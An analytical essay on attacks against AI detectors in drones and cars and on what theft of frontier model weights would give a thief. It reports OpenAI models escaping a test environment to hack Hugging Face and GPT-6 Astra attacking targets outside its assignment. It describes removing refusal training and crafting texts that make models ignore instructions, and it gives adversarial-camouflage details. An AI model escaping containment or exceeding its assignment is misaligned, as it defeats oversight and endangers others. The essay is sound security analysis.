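An army could use a captured drone in the same way to compare ordinary camouflage. For example, engineers with a working detector could set the plastic sheets around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia at 20 different angles, photograph each arrangement, and learn within a day which one gets the lowest scores. Without the detector, they would have to test the sheets on free detectors, which may respond differently, or learn from real attacks, which could kill people and whose outcomes also depend on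 wind, jamming and luck. The same tests could help them choose decoys by showing which cheap imitation of a truck gets the highest score. RAND's study covered only hiding objects and left decoys for later research.

A weapon is harder to test countermeasures on than a home camera, because it may not report any scores. An attack drone with encrypted software may reveal only how it would steer, so engineers would know whether it turned towards a tank but not how close it came to ignoring the tank. If they recovered the weights, they could run their own copy of the model and read every score. For many armies, this may be more useful than being able to calculate an abstract pattern, because it would help them improve the netting, paint and decoys they already know how to make.

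## How long such countermeasures work in the field

A pattern that works on a test bench still has to work on a moving truck in changing light. If it does, the drone's owner will eventually notice and change the software. The useful life of a countermeasure is therefore roughly

useful life = time to notice + time to develop a fix + time to install it

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, which measured how much having the weights helps an attack on small images, gives rough times for each step of the owner's response. The time needed to notice a problem depends on luck and on how often somebody checks the system. This step is the hardest to predict, because an owner whose drone misses a hidden truck sees only an empty road. Developing a fix takes days to weeks. Installing a software update takes hours, but training people in new procedures takes weeks.

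### A Jeep with printed patches

In an outdoor test from the same study, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage, open desert and a few buildings, while a photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three detectors on the footage, all with the same architecture but each trained on a different set of aerial or satellite images. The researchers knew everything about all three detectors, as someone who had recovered the weights would.

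Patches added digitally to pictures from the training collections cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches had much less effect. In the examples from 100 feet, two of the detectors reported the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the printed patches no longer interfered with the detectors because the camera couldn't make out the pattern.

The detectors were poorly suited to the test. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not meant for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. All three still found the unpatched Jeep in most frames, so there were detections for the patches to prevent. The study gives no detection rate for the printed patches, so it is hard to say how strong their effect was at low altitude.

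Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in surveillance aircraft flying at about 25,000 feet. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to fool those aircraft, which rules out moving vehicles. Attack drones come much closer, but their cameras can also blur a pattern at a distance. With the 60-degree lens and 640-pixel frame from the earlier example, each pixel covers about 90 centimetres at a distance of 500 metres. Stripes 30 centimetres wide would blur into grey until the drone was within about 165 metres, and a finer pattern would blur until it was closer still. The Hornet, the American drone that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks, locks on from 300 to 500 metres. Its lens specifications aren't public, and a narrower lens would show the pattern sooner. With a wide lens, the detector could find the truck before the paint had any effect, and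 the paint would then have to disrupt the software that follows the truck.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Even a very good patch would give a moving vehicle away, according to a short calculation in the RAND study. Suppose the patch hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, and the camera records 30 frames a second:

average time between detections = 1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues think the detections are frequent enough for clever software to follow the vehicle accurately. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres between detections. On an empty road, the software could easily link one detection to the next, but in traffic it might confuse the truck with another one.

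An endnote adds that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a failure in the next. The average of 3.3 seconds doesn't depend on this assumption, because 1% of the frames fail either way. Correlation changes how the failures are spread out. If they are independent, the chance that the truck stays hidden for a whole minute is 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 70 million. If all the frames in each ten-second stretch succeed or fail together, a minute has only six independent chances of failure, and the chance that the truck stays hidden is 0.99⁶, or 94%. The detector would then see the truck in 300 frames in a row, but only about once every 17 minutes.

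Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view, so their errors are surely correlated. The Jeep test supports this, since the patches worked or failed depending on the drone's height. The calculation therefore probably overstates how hard it is to hide from a drone that watches from a steady distance. But when a drone closes in on its target, its view keeps changing, so a pattern that works at 30 metres may fail at ten.

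### Traffic signs

Tests on road signs measure this problem better. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, printed three published attacks as stickers for a stop sign and measured how often a detector missed the sign from up to 30 metres away. In the tests below, each sticker's designer had the detector's weights.

| Attack | Best distance | Worst distance | Average | Estimate for the whole approach |
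|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 100% | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 100% | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 88.9% | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last column matters because many cars remember signs. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four commercial cars they tested still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then the chances are

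hiding a real sign: xᵐ

creating a false one: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five moments and a 50% chance of success at each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time.

These formulas also assume independent errors, so they may understate how often hiding succeeds. But correlated errors can't make an attack work if it fails in 90% of frames at one distance. The car has to pass through that distance, so the average is a poor guide to what happens on the road.

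Wang and colleagues also estimated how well the stickers would work over the whole approach against six other open models. SIB scored 12.4%, far below the 45.1% it reached when its designer had the weights. The other two attacks did better against these models (14.5% and 11.0%) than against the ones they were designed for. A designer with the weights can therefore still produce a sticker that fails outdoors. The results don't show that having the weights is a disadvantage, because the models differed in age and design.

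Before making these estimates, Wang and colleagues had tested real cars, whose weights they didn't have. They designed stickers using two open detectors and tried them on four recent cars from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They didn't say which result belongs to which car. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign type made 30 combinations, which they tried three times each. Two combinations, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

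Three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, so "every time" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The tests also took place in sunshine on a rooftop car park at 5 miles an hour, so the sign stayed in each car's view much longer than it would have on a road. Some of the failed attacks might have worked at normal speeds.

The two successes show why a captured or purchased machine can be useful even if nobody can read its weights. An attacker could not have learned from the open detectors which two combinations would work, but someone with that car could have found out in an afternoon.

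### How an owner repairs a model

Once a detector's owner has seen a countermeasure, the obvious response is to retrain the detector on examples of it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from the echoes that a moving aircraft records. They simulated a corner reflector one foot wide on top of ten types of military vehicle. The reflector's metal plates, set at right angles to one another, send the signal straight back, so the reflector appears as a bright spot. The researchers measured the detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines how well the detector finds objects with how well it names them.

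| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| A reflector in the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining removed almost all of the reflector's benefit, but this was an easy case because the simulated reflector always had the same size and position. An army that kept moving its reflectors might keep the benefit for longer. The researchers expect that large enough reflectors would cover a vehicle's echo completely, and retraining can't restore information that the radar never recorded. But the other side would also see a large bright spot and know where to send a camera.

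New weights alone may protect the owner very little. In RAND's test on small pictures, an attacker who already had the defender's training data and architecture gained only 2 points from also having the weights. If an owner responds to a theft by training the same network again on the same pictures, the thief's copy is about as close to the new model as that attacker's proxy was to its target, so the owner gains only about 2 points. To do better, the owner has to train the network on the countermeasure itself or change the design. Switching to a different model may well be enough against precise attacks such as the FlyTrap umbrella, whose best pattern lost most of its effect on other trackers.

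An owner could also prepare for theft by splitting the training data, training a model on each part, and keeping all but one in reserve. In RAND's test, this did more harm than good. Under attack by someone without the weights, a single model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while each of three models trained on split data kept only 10–12%. The owner would therefore lose 6 to 8 points before a theft. Switching to a spare afterward would gain only 2 to 4 points, because a full model still keeps 8% when the attacker has its weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend spares only where such a theft is very likely. A weapon that crashes behind enemy lines every day meets that condition, but its maker would still need enough data to train several good models.

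Other repairs work because calculated patterns are fragile. The owner can resize each frame before the detector processes it, or run several detectors tuned to different sizes, since a patch is unlikely to fool all of them. Scrambling the pixels in a secret order also weakened attacks in RAND's test, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

A second type of sensor is a more basic obstacle, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar, but sensors can fail together. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By RAND's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement.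 Uber later made the software keep that record, which didn't require a better detector, and federal investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. Keeping a record of earlier detections is also what makes it so hard to hide a stop sign from a car.

### The Hornet after its capture

The Hornet is the best available example of an AI-guided drone that stayed in use after an opposing army took it apart. Russia had many Hornet wrecks by May 2026, although it's unclear whether anyone there has read the software.

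The most visible Russian response was to paint army trucks. *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), published by the Russian news site Lenta.ru in early June, describes trucks covered in white stripes. The stripes were meant to distort a truck's outline so that a drone couldn't match it with the targets it had been trained to recognize.

Two outside specialists thought the paint could have some effect. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the detector's training pictures. The drone's makers would have to retrain the detector on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared by the time he spoke. This approach doesn't require the detector's weights, because it relies on the paint being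 unfamiliar. Engineers with a working Hornet could have used the drone to choose the stripes, but none of the reports mentions this, and the variety of styles looks more like trial and error.

The paint also has to fool the Hornet's operator, who decides which target to attack. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais* (2026), a Lithuanian article, reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express expected little more than a small psychological effect on the operator, who might not even notice the stripes through a thermal camera. Most Hornets carry daytime cameras, but Russian reports from early spring describe an experimental thermal one. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that bold stripes make a truck more conspicuous to anyone watching the video.

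That article also describes how hard it was to judge the original "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. The British navy found in 1918 that submarines had attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ones on 1.12%. But of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. The paint could have helped despite the higher attack rate if the navy had painted the ships on the most dangerous routes first. Nobody has published even this much data on striped trucks.

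*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, cites a defence source who said on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance. If Russian engineers had found a cheap pattern that reliably blinded the detector, Ukraine would hardly have relied on the Hornet so heavily all summer.

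The figure suggests, but doesn't prove, that capture hadn't neutralised the Hornet, because it comes from one source and counts drones launched, not trucks destroyed. An army whose drones miss more often may launch more of them. Operators could also have picked out painted trucks by eye when the software failed to mark them.

Hornets flown in September may also have carried a different AI model from those flown in May. According to the Russian analyses that Shumlianskyi collected, the manufacturer treats the drone as a test platform, watches how Russian forces respond, and quickly changes the design. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed group for military technology, told RFE/RL that it was continuously adapting to new camouflage. Weights that Russia recovered in May might have been several versions old by the end of summer.

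By autumn, the Hornet had lost some of its advantage. In *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*, the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН quotes a senior lieutenant with the call sign Alex, who says the Russians have to some extent found ways to counter it but doesn't describe them. He also mentions problems with Starlink, the American satellite service that connects many of these drones to their operators.

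Those problems could also explain any decline. From October, Ukrainian units ran into a 100-mile-an-hour speed limit on the military version of the service, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. Pilots said that slower drones were easier to shoot down and that they needed more of them for each target. ua.news' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel* reports that the Institute for the Study of War's sources also mentioned cancelled missions. The limit should hardly affect the Hornet, which cruises at 62 to 75 miles an hour and can make its final dive without a link. But the pilots also told Mint that connections sometimes failed at low speeds, which would affect any drone whose operator has to choose the target.

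### What works without the weights

The countermeasures that Russian soldiers themselves recommend against the Hornet mostly target its radio link or the aircraft itself. In *Российские военные нашли способ противодействия американским "Хорнетам"* (Тюлюбаева, 2026), an article for Russian state television, an artillery commander says that jamming works if the crew switches the jammer on in advance, and that radar detects the drone well. This seems to contradict Shumlianskyi's Russian sources, who found most jammers on vehicles ineffective. Both could be right, because a jammer that is already running may cut off the operator before they have chosen a target, whereas one switched on late can't stop a drone that is diving by itself.

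The sources disagree about guns too. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet is extremely difficult to bring down with small arms unless a bullet hits the flight controller, warhead or battery, and that small interceptor drones work best. In a later account from Russia's defence ministry, aif.ru's *Минобороны РФ*, a gunner says a shotgun is sometimes the most effective weapon. He also accuses the Hornets' operators of flying them next to civilian cars so that Russian soldiers won't shoot. Like the artillery commander, he speaks for one side in the war.

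A military can also fool software with disguises and decoys without knowing its weights. In 2023 Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers and other valuable aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles.

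| Countermeasure | What it acts on | Can the owner undo it by retraining the detector? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio link | No | Too late once the drone has locked on |
| Interceptors and guns | Aircraft | No | Somebody has to spot the drone in time |
| Nets | Final approach | No | Russian analysts call roadside nets ineffective against the Hornet |
| Unusual paint or tyres | Detector | Usually | People and thermal cameras may still recognise the target |
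| Decoys | Detector and operator | Partly | The other side learns what they look like |
| Calculated pattern | Detector | Usually | Sensitive to distance and angle |

Only the countermeasure in the last row gains much from recovered weights, and the weakness it exploits is among the easiest to fix. To counter a jammer, the manufacturer has to change the drone's radios or make it fly without a link, which takes longer than a software update. The most lasting benefit of capturing a Hornet may therefore come from its radios. The Russian analysts listed its frequency bands, most of which ordinary drone detectors don't cover, and a unit that knows them can buy or build equipment that does. Testing the drone's recovered detection model on a bench would still help a unit choose paint and decoys, but only for weeks or months at a time.

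### Who needs the countermeasure to last

For a car, the model's owner and the people at risk both want a quick repair. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the car's manufacturer. There seems to be no public figure for how quickly a manufacturer has fixed such a weakness across a whole fleet. RAND's estimate of hours applies to an owner who can order every machine to update. Car makers also have to check that a new network hasn't become worse at something else, and some cars may have to go to a workshop. If 30% of the remaining cars received the update each week, 24% of the fleet would still have the old software after four weeks and about 1% after twelve. The 30% is invented, but any such process leaves a few cars vulnerable for a long time.

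Road authorities can undo some attacks much faster, because removing a sticker from a stop sign protects every car that passes. False signs may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues estimated that, over the whole approach, one attack created a false stop sign 88% of the time when the attacker had the model's weights and 64% without them. A longer memory protects a car against hidden signs but makes it easier to fool with false ones, so a manufacturer can't fix both problems by adjusting the memory alone.

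People threatened by a weapon want countermeasures against it to keep working. Families in Zaporizhzhia would be safer if plastic sheets around propane tanks kept confusing Russian drones for years, and the engineers who worked out how to angle them would have good reason to keep that secret. A researcher who finds a weakness in a car, by contrast, tells the manufacturer first. The same sheets could also hide an ammunition truck, so neither army can treat the other's camouflage as harmless.

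Updating a weapon to overcome these countermeasures can also endanger civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers have to keep a weapon's target categories narrow, so that a detector trained on military buses doesn't also pick out school buses. Stripes and swirls painted on trucks give developers a reason to broaden those categories. A detector that has learned to accept trucks in any colour or pattern may have more trouble telling army trucks from civilian ones, and both use the same roads behind the front.

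## What theft of a frontier model gives the thief

Someone who copies a Hornet's detector can run it in another drone or study how to fool it, whereas someone who steals a frontier model can use it for almost any work that people do on a computer. How much the frontier model adds to what the thief could already do depends mainly on how many copies the thief can run and how soon an equally good model becomes freely available.

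### Running a copy without supervision

In a 2024 study, RAND named only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four tokens make about three words, so 100,000 words, the length of a long novel, would cost less than 70 cents. The newest models may cost several times as much to run, but that is still very little compared with the cost of training one.

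A thief with a stolen frontier model could use it without a filter blocking requests or the developer seeing them. Hugging Face, the site where Mistral publishes its models, got the same two advantages from an open-weight model after a break-in in July 2026. It wanted an AI model to analyse the attack, but the safety filters of closed commercial models blocked its requests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, so the attacker's data and the stolen passwords never left its systems.

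Some safeguards are separate programs, such as a classifier on the developer's server that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A thief who copies only the weights can run the model without the classifier. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can remove this safety training. Refusal is learned behaviour, so further training can change it.

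The loss of safeguards matters most for a model that its developer considers safe only with them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how several developers now rely on safeguards. Google DeepMind uses classifiers, and xAI says it filters requests related to biological and chemical weapons. According to the article, neither company has published enough to show how well these filters work. After a theft, even perfect filters would not limit what the thief could do.

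A model without its safety training may also be harder for the thief to control, and a spy agency that wants to stay hidden has little use for a copy that attacks targets on its own initiative. Three OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in after escaping from a test environment. According to a person Business Standard quotes anonymously, one of them was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers didn't intend, and hadn't gone through some of the usual training.

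### Hacking, biology and AI research

The Hugging Face break-in is also some of the best public evidence of what a stolen model could do. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. Anonymous sources told Business Standard that the hack took the models hours, while a talented person would typically need a couple of weeks. The comparison is rough, but the conditions were much like those a rich state would have after a theft, with capable models, no safeguards and plenty of computing power.

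In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's own risk scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These attacks are evidence of the model's skill, and also that it does not reliably stay within its assignment.

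Thieves may also be able to use a stolen model for codebreaking. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language article, reports an early December 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that unpublished discoveries by AI developers might make it possible to break widely used encryption. An adversary who stole the discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Daily Sabah adds that a joint statement by the NSA and other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. A spy could steal the written results without stealing the model, but someone with the weights could ask the model to find the results again, and could keep trying after the developer had secured its documents.

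The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found that AI models gave novices no significant benefit in laboratory work on the trial's main measure.

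These findings are compatible. The trial used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, and its participants were beginners, whose main obstacle may have been a lack of practical skill. A well-funded laboratory already has skilled staff who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a lone amateur would have gained little from a model stolen in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a state would gain from stealing one today.

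For AI research, the main figures come from Anthropic. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A simple formula shows why a large share of the work need not mean a large gain in speed:

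greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work the model does)

If the model did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A thief who used the model this way for four months would gain about six weeks. To double the pace, the model would have to do half the work. This is only a rough guide because the 26% doesn't measure hours saved, and it could soon be out of date because the share rose so quickly in 2026.

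The weights also help a thief attack the owner's customers. The method for calculating a patch against a detector can produce texts that make a language model ignore its instructions. The thief can perfect these texts in private and then attack companies that use the original model. The developer can retrain its model against such texts, as a drone maker can against painted stripes. Thiergart similarly warns that stolen research secrets can help an adversary sabotage the developer.

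### How hard the theft would be

RAND lists 38 ways to access a developer's weights and groups them into nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND's experts considered eight of the 38 probably out of reach for criminals and other non-state attackers but feasible for leading states.

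The study then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each is likely to stop. The last column gives one measure typical of each level. The first four measures are RAND's, and the fifth comes from Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group working towards that level.

| Level | Likely to stop | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls for sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops |
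| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Disconnecting systems from outside networks |

The fourth measure works because frontier models are large. If the hardware limited outbound data to one megabyte a second, transferring a file the size of Mistral Large 4 would take 24 days.

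Assessments of the leading developers' security have changed little in eighteen months. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were completing level 2 and approaching level 3, with some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. A December 2026 Financial Times report, based on two anonymous sources, placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in World Journal, agrees that neither has fully reached level 3 and says that going further would slow the developers down and cost them money.

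If these assessments are right, a determined state could probably steal the weights, while criminals would find it difficult. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a state can try more than once. In a hypothetical case where each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice, a failed attempt would alert the developer and make the next one harder.

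No public source confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer. RAND counted two earlier leaks, one of a Meta model in 2023 and one of a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had shared its weights with outside researchers and Mistral with a customer, so neither thief had to break into a guarded data centre.

Lesser breaches are well known. A hacker reportedly read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. The group could send requests to the model but apparently didn't get the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

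In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, who worked for both companies, says he is 90% sure that Chinese spies have infiltrated them. The article gives no evidence beyond his judgement. But the lack of a confirmed theft isn't very reassuring, because many of the security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have as much reason to keep quiet as an army that had copied an enemy's detector.

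### What the weights reveal about methods

A thief who wants to build the next model needs to know how the developer trained the current one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge, which includes new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training. Stolen methods may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but the thief would still have to train one, whereas stolen weights provide a working model immediately.

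The weights show some of these methods, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how the developer divided it into sub-networks. They don't contain the training images and text, the order in which the developer used them, or records of failed experiments. The thief therefore lacks the means to produce the next version, as does an army with a captured detector.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful. The basic idea can be explained in a short conversation. Dozens of researchers have to know such an idea, so developers can't confine it to a few servers as they can with weights.

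The study also gives a figure that helps to estimate what the methods are worth. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Methods that are t months ahead therefore reduce the computing power needed by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 8)

For methods four months ahead, the factor is 1.41, so the thief would need about 29% less computing power for the same result. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. At the average rate, China would need methods 32 months ahead to make up for that difference. A single breakthrough could be worth far more than the average, but stolen methods usually can't replace chips.

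Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better methods. But analysts estimate that the company spent well over 500 million dollars on hardware in total, compared with the 5.6 million it reported for the final training run. A group without hardware on that scale could at best sell the stolen methods to someone who had it.

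### Who has the computers

A frontier model is useful only to somebody who can run it, and the necessary chips are expensive and scarce. This strongly limits what small groups could do with a stolen model. Suppose one copy needs two data-centre servers with eight processors each and can work on 40 tasks at once. A criminal gang with two such servers could keep 40 tasks running day and night. That could be enough for fraud or extortion, but not for attacking thousands of organisations in a week.

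For a state, computing power would limit how much it could use the stolen model more than whether it could use it at all. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors, enough for 500 such servers. Those servers could run 250 copies of the model and work on 10,000 tasks at once. Over four months, the state could get 40,000 task-months of work from the model, compared with 160 for the gang. The state would also need fewer processors than a developer training a frontier model, and could start with one copy and add more as chips became available.

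China has to ration its chips more carefully than the United States does. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, says that Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales in November 2026. Every processor running a stolen model is one that cannot be used to train a Chinese model. But a government can reserve a few hundred servers for espionage even if its companies are short of thousands, so the restrictions would probably reduce the damage from a theft without preventing it.

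The computing limit also has a different effect if the thief publishes the file, because anyone who could rent two servers could then run the model. Few private individuals would do so, but thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that developers should reach level 3 because criminals might steal weights and publish them or pass them on.

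### A lead of a few months

Someone who steals a frontier model today gains less than a year over someone who waits for a similar free model, according to two estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. 80,000 Hours says that China's best models score about as well, across dozens of tests, as American models did six and a half months earlier. The estimates cover different groups of models, but the groups overlap because most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

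The thief's lead may be longer than that if the stolen model is one the developer hasn't released. Two of the three models in the Hugging Face break-in were unreleased, and OpenAI said that one of them was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The thief also loses some time getting the copy to work:

thief's lead = time until release + open-weight lag − time to get the copy running

If the developer would have kept the model to itself for three more months, open-weight models trail by four months, and the thief needs one month to set everything up, the thief's lead is six months. For a model already on sale, it would be three. Open-weight models can also trail by much longer in the one skill the thief cares about than they do on average across many tests.

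Even a six-month lead over open-weight models would be of little use to most criminals. Someone who wants fluent fraudulent emails can already get them from an open-weight model, and a better model wouldn't make the emails much more convincing. A stolen frontier model helps most when it can do something important that open-weight models can't yet do at all.

A state can also use a short lead to gain lasting advantages. If it runs 10,000 tasks at once to search for weaknesses in foreign networks, some will succeed before the owners learn of the danger. The state can keep its access long after a free model has caught up, since most such intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. The makers of the affected software could use the original model to find and close the same holes, but each repair has to reach every customer's computer, because an intruder needs only one that is still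 unprotected.

Gaining a few months could become more valuable if AI models take over most of AI research. Thiergart expects a "snowball point" after which each model speeds up work on the next, and thinks that a country delayed by sabotage at that moment might never catch up. By the same reasoning, a theft just before that point could help the thief far more than a theft today. Anthropic's figures don't show that this point has arrived. In the calculation above, four months with the model saved about six weeks of research, which is a much weaker effect than the one Thiergart expects.

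### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A rival that can query a model may not need to steal it, because it can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods because the new model partly reproduces the original's capabilities.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling frontier models on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six companies' campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Townsend (2026), reporting the same warning in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes the aim as collecting outputs and understanding how the model reasons in order to train a different one. Separately,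 Reuters found evidence in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company reports and other documents that distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal.

Distillation is a good substitute for theft for a company that wants a cheap model with one or two strong skills. It avoids a risky break-in and produces a smaller model that costs less to run. But Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The developer can also hinder distillation by closing suspicious accounts or limiting the number of requests from each account.

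Someone with the stolen weights can distil the model much more thoroughly than a customer can. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. It may give 60% to "bridge", 30% to "road" and small amounts to thousands of others. A customer usually sees only "bridge", while the thief can record all the probabilities and train another model to match them. The thief also faces no limit on requests and can distil a model that isn't on sale.

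| Route | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | A complete model without monitoring | Most of the training methods and all later versions |
| Stealing the methods | Help with every later model | A working model |
| Distillation through accounts | Selected skills in a smaller model | Many other abilities, and models not on sale |
| Open-weight model | A complete model for free | The last few months of progress |

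The last two routes are connected. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. If distillation is an important part of that help, the open-weight lag is short partly because developers let the public query their best models. A developer that blocks distillation or keeps its best model internal would then lengthen the lag and make its weights more worth stealing. Free and distilled models therefore reduce the value of a theft most for models the public can already use.

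### What a frontier model can do for a detector

A frontier model can help to build a detector. The Russian freelancers who trained a classifier on combat footage wrote much of their software with Claude. A general-purpose model that accepts pictures can also do some of the labelling. Suppose a maker of delivery robots has 50,000 street photographs and wants to know which contain pedestrians. A person who spent 15 seconds on each would need 208 hours. If the model used 1,500 tokens per picture, the job would cost 375 dollars at RAND's 2024 price, though somebody would still have to check a sample.

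This work doesn't require stealing a model, because the freelancers used Claude as customers. If they had held the weights themselves, Anthropic couldn't have seen their work or stopped it. An open-weight model would have given them the same freedom, though it would have been somewhat less capable. Even with a model's help, the freelancers still had to find footage, and a general-purpose model may mislabel a rare radar vehicle if its training included few pictures of it.

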